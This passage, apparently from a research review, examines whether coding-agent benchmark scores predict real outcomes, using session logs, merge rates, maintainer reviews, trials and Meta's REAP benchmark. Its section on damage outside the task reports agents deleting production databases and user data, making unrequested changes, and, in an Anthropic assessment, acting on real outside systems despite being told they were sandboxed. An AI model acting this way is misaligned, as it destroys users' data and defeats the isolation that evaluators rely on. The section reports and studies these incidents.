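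These figures are very different from those for raw repositories, where 65% of attempts on GitTaskBench failed at setup, but the two results are compatible. Developers who use an agent in a project they have worked on for months have usually got it running already, whereas agents on GitTaskBench have to set up the repository from scratch. Developers may also avoid giving agents the projects that are hardest to run.

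Users may report environment problems to the tool's maker instead of complaining to the agent. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, examined 3,864 bugs that users had reported in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They classed 7.6% as compatibility bugs, meaning that a feature works in one environment but fails in another. One user couldn't start Claude Code on Ubuntu because the machine's version of Node.js, the software that runs the tool, was unsupported. A session log may not record such a failure, since the session never began.

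The 7.6% is a share of bug reports. It can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble. Zhang and colleagues also removed reports that turned out to be users' own configuration errors, which a company would want to count when estimating how an agent will perform on its laptops.

### How much agent-written code developers keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) measured how much of an agent's code ends up in the project. Its data come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions. The September release has almost 18,000, from 707 repositories.

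The researchers replayed each agent's file edits in order, marked every line the agent wrote and checked which lines were in the commit. In the September release, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote were committed. Developers deleted about 30% before committing, and agents replaced about 8%. Excluding the lines that agents replaced, 65.4% survived.

Both figures count lines instead of tasks, which is one reason neither is a success rate. Suppose an agent writes one feature of 900 lines and nine fixes of 10 lines each. If the developer keeps only the feature, 91% of the lines survive although nine of the ten tasks failed. Keeping only the fixes would give a survival rate of 9%, even though nine tasks succeeded.

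Code that developers keep isn't necessarily correct, either. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% when the developer wrote a larger share. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less careful review. An automatic security checker found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code and 0.15 when the developer wrote more, so less careful review is a real possibility.

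Code that a developer throws away may still have been useful, for example as a draft. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in any form, four reappeared nearly unchanged and four resembled code in the commit. The measure also leaves out the 25% of sessions in which the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other work, such as explaining code or finding a bug.

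The most serious gap is that failed sessions are more likely to be missing. If a developer abandons everything the agent did, there is no commit and the log never reaches the public repository. For their other outcome measure, Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculated that if 20% of all sessions were missing because they had been abandoned, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

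The share of agent-written lines that reached a commit rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in September. Over the same period, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the number of repositories more than tripled. Better agents and a different mix of developers and projects may each explain some of the rise.

Complaint rates also vary widely between studies. In SWE-chat's April release, developers pushed back in 41% of turns, where a turn is one message and the agent's response. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports only about five failures per 100 turns at the command line, although most of its command-line sessions come from that same release. The difference is probably mainly due to the definitions. SWE-chat counts every correction, including those that only supply a missing detail, while the other study counts only episodes that materially held up the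 work. A company would need to use the same definition to compare its own complaint rate with either figure.

### Agents that run in the cloud

Anyone can read the logs of GitHub's cloud agent sessions in public repositories, so researchers can collect them without developers opting in. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories, dating from May 2025 to September 2026. A typical log contains the request, the agent's written reasoning, each command with its result, and the number of tokens used. The dataset links sessions to pull requests and to the records of the automated jobs that ran them. It includes sessions that ended in an error, which makes it less biased towards success than SWE-chat.

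Richards and colleagues report that an average session involved 45.6 tool calls, and that 37.4% of all tool calls were shell operations. Another 14.2% concerned "setup and progress", a category that combines preparing the environment with keeping a to-do list. This figure doesn't show whether the preparation worked, and they report no failure or setup rates.

Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, collected logs for 7,631 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent had opened. They dropped 49 (0.6%) because Copilot crashed or timed out before doing any work in at least one session. That figure is a minimum for environment problems, since it excludes every session in which the agent started normally but couldn't build the project.

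Even a full count of setup failures in these logs would be weak evidence of how often setup fails on developers' laptops, because each cloud session starts in a fresh sandbox on GitHub's infrastructure, which is more like a benchmark container. But the requests and projects are real, so the logs could show how well benchmark results hold for ordinary requests in a prepared environment. That is the right comparison for a company that plans to use cloud agents.

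### Damage outside the task

Damage that the tests don't detect disappears with a benchmark container, but it remains on a developer's machine.

In the 20,574 sessions, damage was uncommon and usually minor. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that in 90.5% of the failures, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, about one for every 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse. That count is approximate because the model's damage ratings were the least accurate of its labels.

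One of the 11 began with a request for help with passwordless login. The agent edited the configuration of Amazon Cognito, the service that stored the site's user accounts, and the edit replaced the store and destroyed existing users' data. According to the developer, the agent's next changes would have deleted the store again. The agent's work might have passed a benchmark that tested only whether people could log in, because the benchmark's container would have held no real accounts.

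Unrequested changes are more common and usually less harmful. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the shape of the whole presentation, even though the developer wanted landscape. An extra edit like this lowers a benchmark score only if it breaks a test.

The kind of damage an agent does seems to depend on where it runs. Among failures that did damage, 7.8% of those on the command line affected something outside the project, such as a live service, compared with 1.6% of those in editors. Command-line agents often deploy software and call outside services, so they have more opportunities to do this kind of harm. The command-line and editor sessions also involved different agents and different work, so the command line itself may not be the cause.

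The session study has no separate category for exposed passwords and keys. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers them in an analysis of 290 public reports about agents misusing files. In 207 of these, the agent did harm or somebody demonstrated an attack. Overwriting and other harmful writing made up 44% of those cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. One agent removed the machine's whole set of programming tools while trying to fix a missing header file.

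Among the public reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss. In the session study, only 0.8% of the damage was even hard to reverse. Although the definitions differ, much of this gap must come from developers rarely posting about damage they can quickly undo. The public reports show what can go wrong, but the session logs give a better idea of how often it does, at least among developers who share their logs.

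Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether features of the environment caused security incidents involving AI agents. They collected 253 reports and rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, each in two versions that differed only in whether the hazard blamed in the report was present. In one of these incidents, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The project's tests used the production database in the hazardous version and a temporary one in the control, as they would in a benchmark container. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the hazardous runs and in none of the 15 control runs.

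Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The researchers chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so these are not rates for everyday work. But they show that an agent can look almost harmless in a container and still do damage where it can reach a real database. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker.

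Isolation can also fail without the evaluators noticing. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which its models acted on real outside systems during security tests, after being told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. The company concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so the incidents are little evidence of how often a coding agent will cause harm, but they show that evaluators need to check a test environment's isolation.

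### What the logs leave out

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and this choice alone can reverse a comparison between environments. For example, an agent could do worse on Windows with both easy and hard tasks, yet have a higher overall success rate there because Windows users have learned to give it mostly easy ones.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are easy | Overall success |
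|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Windows | 70% | 30% | 90% | 66% |

Logs from these users would make Windows look like the better environment. Researchers could correct for this by comparing tasks of similar difficulty, but logs don't record difficulty, and they omit the tasks that developers did without the agent.

The developers in the logs are also not a random sample. SpecStory and Entire attract early adopters who are willing to publish their conversations, and about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of Entire's makers. AgentLogs was collected without needing developers' consent, but only 2.18% of the popular public repositories that Richards and colleagues searched had used cloud agents. None of these collections covers private company code, where agents may struggle with undocumented systems or benefit from well-organised ones.

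Complaints also miss failures that developers deal with silently. In one case that Sohail and colleagues describe, Copilot edited 14 files and the developer closed the pull request without comment. The developer later fixed the issue by editing two files. Sohail and colleagues analysed 7,581 pull requests, and in 58% of them developers gave Copilot no further instructions. A study based on complaints to the agent would count none of these as failures, yet developers closed 1,647 of them without merging. They may have closed some for other reasons, such as a change of plan, but probably not all of them.

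Silent failures also distort comparisons between kinds of failure. A developer can fix a small coding mistake in an editor without telling the agent, but would probably object if the agent kept ignoring an instruction. The 38% share of complaints that concern broken instructions may therefore overstate how common that problem is compared with faulty code.

None of these studies reports failure rates by operating system. SWE-chat keeps commands and file paths, which may reveal the operating system in some sessions, so a researcher could try to sort those sessions by system. AgentLogs is not useful for this question because all its sessions ran in GitHub's sandboxes, not on developers' own machines.

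Researchers could use AgentLogs and SWE-chat to compare failure rates across types of project. AgentLogs records each repository's main programming language, size and topics, and SWE-chat classifies repositories as applications, developer tools or other projects. Researchers would first have to define failure, however. The status of the automated job in AgentLogs isn't enough, because a job can finish normally after the agent has written a wrong fix.

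The companies that run the agents have far more data. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users, all from June 2026. The paper studies the load the sessions put on Microsoft's computers rather than whether they succeeded, and it reports only totals. So far, the only published comparisons of success on Linux and Windows are the experiments, each with a few dozen Windows tasks.

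## Studies of whether benchmark gains become finished work

Session logs are a poor basis for comparing models, because developers choose which model to use and which tasks to give it. In June 2026 a US export control directive removed one model from the market for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this as a natural experiment, since an outside event had changed which models developers could use, much as a researcher might have done on purpose.

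Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it for every customer on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. During the suspension, most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. If that 10.8-point lead means more finished work, the same developers should have finished less while Fable 5 was suspended.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

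Claude Code can credit the model that helped write a change, and the credit sometimes appears in the pull request description. Hua searched public GitHub projects for these credits and found 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and had no pull requests naming Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged into the project's code within seven days.

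| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Share of the 297 developers' pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet available |
| First access | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% |
| Restored access | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% |

A difference-in-differences model subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. As an invented example, suppose that Fable 5 users merge 94% of their pull requests with the model and 91% without it, while the comparison group goes from 93% to 92% over the same dates. One point of the three-point fall happened to everyone, so the estimated effect of Fable 5 is 2 points. Hua's version works on individual pull requests:

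```
Y_it = α_i + γ_t + β0·P0_it + β1·P1_it + β3·P3_it + ε_it
```

Y is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. α_i is the developer's usual merge rate, γ_t is the effect of anything that influenced everyone that day, and ε_it is the remaining variation. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests before the release, during first access and after access returned. The suspension period has no term, so each β is a difference from that period. The effect of access is the average of β1 and β3. This estimate assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel if Fable 5 had stayed available.

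The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on the merge rate was +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain.

The coefficient β0 is a check, because it compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5 and should be close to zero. Its estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure. Ordinary drift between the two groups could therefore have hidden or produced a gain of a point or two.

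### Five upgrades

Hua also compared developers' merge rates in the week before and the week after they switched to a newly released model. This analysis covers 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests, so its estimates are more precise. However, the developers chose to switch, and other things may have changed for them during those two weeks.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro in points | Change in merge rate in points | 95% interval |
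|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |
| All five combined | | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.2 |

The largest benchmark gain came with the second-largest fall in the merge rate. A fault in Claude Code in April may explain part of the fall in the first row. Merge rates also fell slightly among developers who didn't switch, and subtracting their change leaves a change of −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9).

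Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%.

### How much room there was to improve

Most pull requests would have been merged anyway. In the two weeks before Fable 5 came out, developers who later used it merged 92.7% of their pull requests within seven days, and the developers in the upgrade analysis started at 95.0%. Neither rate could have risen by 10.8 points, because that would have put it above 100%.

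For this reason, Hua warns against comparing benchmark points with merge-rate points. Comparing the percentage reduction in failures is fairer. Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks and Fable 5 failed 20.0%, which is about 35% fewer. During the suspension, 8.2% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were not merged within seven days. If they had used Fable 5 constantly and it had prevented 35% of those failures, the merge rate would have been 2.9 points higher. But the developers named it in only about half of their pull requests while they had access, so the expected rise is about 1.6 points. Hua's estimate is 1.4 points. The suspension results are therefore as compatible with the full percentage reduction in failures carrying over as they are with no effect.

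The upgrade results are harder to reconcile with benchmark gains carrying over fully. The upgrades reduced benchmark failures by 14% to 51%, or about 27% on average if each upgrade has the same weight as in Hua's combined estimate. A 27% reduction in the 5% of pull requests that went unmerged would raise the merge rate by about 1.4 points. The combined estimate excludes a rise that large, and so does the version that subtracts the change among developers who didn't switch, but a third version, which gives every developer equal weight, is consistent with a rise of up to 2.5 points.

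Automated checks left more room for improvement. Of the pull requests on which GitHub ran tests, builds or similar checks, 19% had at least one failure. That share rose by 0.3 percentage points after the upgrades, whereas a 27% reduction would have lowered it by about 5 points. The interval (−1.4 to +2.0) excludes any reduction of more than 1.4 points. This is probably the study's best evidence that benchmark gains didn't carry over to ordinary work, although some checks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an unreliable test.

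### Who merged the changes, and what they had asked for

A merge usually meant only that the developer was satisfied. Hua checked who merged each of 2,019 pull requests. In 95% of cases it was the person who opened the pull request, and in 90% nobody else had approved the change. The median pull request was merged in less than half an hour. These data would hardly show whether a better model writes code that a demanding reviewer would prefer.

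Developers may also have given the models tasks that both could do. Hua considers this the main explanation, and cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic in which more than half said they could fully hand over only 0 to 20% of their work. Suppose that 5% of developers' requests are as hard as SWE-Bench Pro and both models handle the rest equally well. A real 10.8-point lead on the hard requests would then amount to only about half a point overall. The transport formula corrects for this kind of difference in task mix.

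If developers had saved their hardest work for the stronger model, its merge rate would look too low. Hua found no sign of this in the length of the descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of new features, but these are crude measures of difficulty.

Effort is even harder to observe. A developer with a weaker model may spend an extra hour correcting its work before opening the pull request, and GitHub doesn't record that hour. The Fable 5 users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 afterwards, so they didn't visibly slow down, but they may have worked longer days.

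The sample has weaknesses too. Only about 1% of merged pull requests written with Claude Code name the model in their description. Fable 5 was first available for three days, when people were still trying it out. After access returned, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. One developer accounts for over a quarter of the pull requests in that phase. Capping every developer at 20 pull requests raises the estimated effect to 3.6 points (−1.1 to +8.3).

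The suspension data rule out a rise of more than about 4 percentage points in the merge rate from having access to Fable 5. They constrain the effect of using it much less. The estimate for a pull request written with Fable 5 is a rise of 2.7 points, with an upper limit of 8.0, which is nearly the largest rise possible. The weekly counts rule out a rise of more than about 10% in merged pull requests after an upgrade. None of these figures excludes large time savings, better code or success on work that developers would previously have done themselves.

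Hua's data also show that ranking models by raw merge rate would be misleading. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. Most of this 2.5-point gap came from differences in which developers used each model and in which repositories. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the gap is 0.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

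### What maintainers say about patches that pass

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoided the self-merging problem in a March 2026 study by having project maintainers judge the patches. It recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are all in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025, and said whether they would merge each one. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

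Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed the models' patches with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

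After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points lower than their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

Dividing by the human baseline of 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI patches as often as human ones. Some maintainers may have recognised an old patch from their own project and approved it for that reason, which would make the baseline too high and the AI patches look worse than they are. But METR also told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them not to object to missing new tests, which favoured the models.

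The reasons for rejection included poor style, breaking other code, and failing to solve the problem. Many style problems are easy to fix once someone points them out, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. So METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompting to remove many of the objections.

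The review is strong evidence that maintainers would accept far fewer than 60% of the patches from a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, at least for models of that generation. It is weaker evidence about differences between models. METR found that maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 5.5, and the gap shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only the best model at each date. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of Anthropic's models, so two agents with similar test scores may fare differently with reviewers.

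Hua's developers merged over 90% of their pull requests, while METR's maintainers would have refused half of the passing patches. These results don't conflict, because Hua's developers could keep correcting the agent until they liked the result and then approve it themselves. The developers in SWE-chat, who kept about 59% of the lines their agents wrote, were also judging work on their own projects. A company in which every change needs a colleague's approval is closer to METR's setting, although the company's agents get feedback and METR's did not.

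Company data suggest that this approval step matters. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study compares firms before and after they adopted AI, so it doesn't show whether a higher-scoring model would ease the review bottleneck or worsen it.

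### Trials that measure time

Merges don't show how long the work took, so METR has also run randomised trials. In the first, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

That trial is dated, because it ran from February to June 2025, when agents were much weaker, but it is still relevant to how people read benchmark scores. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help, yet they slowed these developers down. An agent can solve half of a benchmark and still take up more time than it saves, because people have to write the request, wait for the answer, check it and sometimes throw it away.

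METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for returning and new participants separately.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
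| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means the tasks took less time with AI. On its page, METR calls the second row a "speedup of -18%", which could be misread as a slowdown. Both later intervals include zero.

METR considers the results of the second trial unreliable because developers no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the trial, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

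One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving such issues out of a trial can lower the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

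The real saving was therefore probably larger than the table shows, but by an unknown amount. Time was also hard to measure because some participants ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a task had taken.

Both trials compare AI with no AI, but a buyer who already uses an agent wants to know whether a better one is worth the money. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer to answering that. METR randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

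The result looks very different from Hua's, but several features of the pilot made a large effect more likely. The two models are further apart, at 53.4% and 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. The task was hard enough to fill a working day. The outcome also has no ceiling like the one on merge rates, because a script can nearly always be made a little faster. METR chose the task, so the pilot can't show how often developers have work like it. If such tasks are rare, a model could be nearly twice as fast on them and still barely change the weekly number of pull requests.

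### Rankings by experts and rankings by developers' behaviour

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) pairs a conventional offline benchmark for code review tools with an online record of what users did, so the two can be compared. The offline part has 50 pull requests in which experts marked 136 problems that a good reviewer should find. The online part tracks 18 review tools across more than 500,000 pull requests on GitHub and counts a suggestion as useful if the developer then acted on it.

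Both parts use the same three measures:

- Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that were useful.
- Recall is the share of the real problems that the tool pointed out.
- F1 combines the two as `2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`.

Eleven tools appear in both parts. Their rankings by precision agree fairly well (rank correlation 0.69), although with so few tools the interval is wide, from 0.12 to 0.94. Their rankings by F1 show almost no correlation (−0.05).

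The reason is recall, which depends on what counts as a missed problem. The experts tried to list everything wrong with a change, while developers fix only what matters to them that week. Recall therefore measures different things in the two settings, and so does F1, which is calculated partly from recall. In this invented example, tool A makes a few careful comments and tool B makes many.

| Tool and standard | Precision | Recall | F1 |
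|---|---|---|---|
| A, experts' list | 55% | 35% | 43% |
| B, experts' list | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| A, developers' actions | 75% | 45% | 56% |
| B, developers' actions | 55% | 50% | 52% |

Tool A has higher precision than tool B by both standards and higher F1 by the developers' standard, but B has higher F1 by the experts' standard. A team that picks a review tool by offline F1 could end up with one whose comments its developers mostly ignore.

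Offline scores matched online results better for changes in a single tool than for the ranking of different tools. Zhang and colleagues found five cases where a tool's online F1 had shifted abruptly and they had offline scores from before and after. The offline score moved in the same direction in all five, and in four the two changes were within 3 points of each other. Comparing a tool with itself mostly cancels out any bias each standard has towards tools that make few or many comments.

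Developers' actions are also an imperfect standard, because developers may ignore a correct suggestion or fix the problem in a later pull request that the software doesn't link to the first. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out more than half of the pull requests because nobody did anything visible after the review. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work at firms whose tools it ranks. The results are about code review, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that write code.

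The best-known comparison of this kind for coding agents comes from a vendor, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. Its evaluation engineer says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that Cursor developed its own benchmark, CursorBench, because public scores had stopped matching how developers received new models. The tasks come from real sessions and can be very terse. One consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the evaluators check whether the agent notices.

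Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live users, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) reports that Cursor has published a chart comparing CursorBench scores with results from its users, and uses it to argue that CursorBench matches users' experience better than public benchmarks do.

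An experiment on live users is in principle the best evidence. If the company assigns models to users at random, the experiment directly measures the agent's effect in the target setting, without reweighting. But outsiders can't inspect CursorBench's tasks or the user data, and Cursor sells its own models, which appear in the same rankings. Anthropic also benefits from the engineer's account, which it published as a customer story about how well Fable 5 did.

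Score levels can change between versions of a benchmark, even one drawn from real use. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench. On version 4.0, Cursor lists the later Fable 5.1 at 51.8% and Opus 5.5 in first place at 57.8%. The tasks evidently became harder, and neither Fable score is the share of a developer's requests that the model will complete.

### How success varies with the kind of task

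OpenAI has estimated something closer to that share for its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that employees handed to agents, and how often the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Tasks | Period in 2026 | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
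| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to October | 25% |

The last two rows cover the same company over the same months, yet they differ by 54 points, far more than any two leading models differ on SWE-Bench Pro. Knowing the kind of task may therefore help more in predicting an agent's success rate than knowing which of the top models will do it.

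The spread in success rates also makes the rise between March and October harder to interpret. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks throughout the period. If monitoring grows from 10% to 50% of its tasks and serving makes up the rest, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 52% although the agent hasn't improved. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the doubling can't be attributed to better agents alone. The success rates are also the company's own estimates, and its researchers know far more about using agents than most developers do.

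### The studies compared

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua, suspension | Merge rate up 1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) with Fable 5 | Same developers with and without access | Over 90% of changes were merged anyway, mostly by their authors |
| Hua, upgrades | Merge rate down 0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) | Same developers before and after switching | Developers chose to switch |
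| METR, maintainer review | Adjusted acceptance 24 points below the test score | Tests and maintainers on the same patches | One attempt, no feedback, models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Chen and Stratton | Coding productivity rose more than output | Firms that adopted AI at different times | Compares AI with no AI, not one model with another |
| METR, 2025 trial | 19% more time | Tasks with and without AI | 16 developers, tools from early 2025 |
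| Becker and colleagues, second trial | 18% and 4% less time, both uncertain | Tasks with and without AI | Developers held back the tasks where AI helps most |
| METR, fixed-task pilot | 1.8 times as fast | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 on the same job | One task, which the researchers chose |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rankings agree on precision (0.69) but not F1 (−0.05) | Experts' list and developers' actions | 11 tools, which review code rather than write it |
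| Cursor's chart, described in *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* | Cursor argues that its benchmark matches users' experience better than public ones | Benchmark scores and live users | A vendor's chart that outsiders can't check |
| OpenAI | 25% to 79% of tasks finished without help | Kinds of task within one company | The company's own estimates, with a changing mix of tasks |

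## How to build and report a representative evaluation

Because agents succeed far more often at some kinds of task than at others, an evaluation that mixes tasks in the wrong proportions can give a misleading success rate even if it grades every task correctly. The same is true of environments. A company that wants a score for its own developers can follow these steps:

1. Name the developers and the decision. "Should our 300 payments developers switch from agent A to agent B?" is specific enough to design for. The evaluator should also write down the smallest difference that would change the decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises doing this before the results arrive, so that the observed difference can't redefine what counts as a win.
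2. List the environment features that may change the gap between the agents. The experiments on operating systems, setup, stray files and harnesses suggest candidates.
3. Measure how often each combination of features occurs. The unit to count is the request, because one developer may send 50 a week and another two. A random sample of 400 requests gives each share to within about 5 percentage points. General developer surveys can't replace this count.
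4. Divide the environments into strata, one for each combination, and sample real machines from each.
5. Run both agents on the same tasks across the strata.
6. Weight each stratum's result by its share of the developers' work, as in the transport formula.
7. Compare the prediction with what happens when developers use the agents.

### Meta's benchmark from real requests

Real tasks with trustworthy grading are hard to obtain. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe how Meta builds them from developers' conversations with its coding assistant. Their software turns each suitable conversation into a task:

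1. It links the conversation to the code change that followed. Meta's assistant logs which of its code developers keep, so the researchers can find the approved and merged change. They drop changes that took more than one conversation, and for their first benchmark, Harvest, they kept only conversations with a single request.
2. It removes unusable requests. Some are automatic templates. Others cite the finished change by number, which would let an agent look up the answer. A language model also removes requests that tests can't judge, such as questions about how the code works.
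3. It reverses the accepted change on today's code and leaves everything else alone. The agent receives the developer's original words and this version of the code.
4. It looks for relevant tests. A build service suggests tests that the change probably affects, and an AI agent reads them and keeps those that depend on the changed code.
5. It runs the remaining tests three times on the reversed code. The first two runs only warm up the build system. A test becomes a fail-to-pass test if the third run fails and the log shows no known infrastructure fault.

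Meta got 132 tasks from tens of thousands of changes. It first ran the tests before checking whether they were relevant, and some failed because they timed out or ran out of memory. Such a test passes later whatever the agent does, so an agent that changed nothing could get credit. Checking relevance first raised the number of tasks from 108 to 132.

Some bad tests probably remain. Two of the researchers checked 25 tests that the AI agent had judged relevant and rejected three. Half the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so one bad test can decide a task's result. Because only the third run counts, the check catches faults in build system startup but not every test that fails at random.

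### Why Meta reverses changes on current code

SWE-bench restores a project to its state just before the fix. Meta can't do this because it keeps its code in one huge shared repository that depends on services outside it. Old source files are still available, but the rest of the old environment is not:

- Code search and navigation services index the latest code and can't go back far.
- Compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days.
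- The build system relies on precomputed indexes that expire within days or weeks, and current tools may be unable to rebuild them for old code.
- Meta keeps test logs only briefly, and company rules may forbid running outdated code near live services.

Jha and colleagues call this the "time travel" problem. Reversing one change on current code avoids it, but only until someone makes a conflicting edit. Tasks become unusable as the repository changes, so Meta has to keep replacing them. Tasks in the busiest code probably become unusable first, and that is where agents are most likely to run into colleagues' edits.

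### What Harvest measured and what it left out

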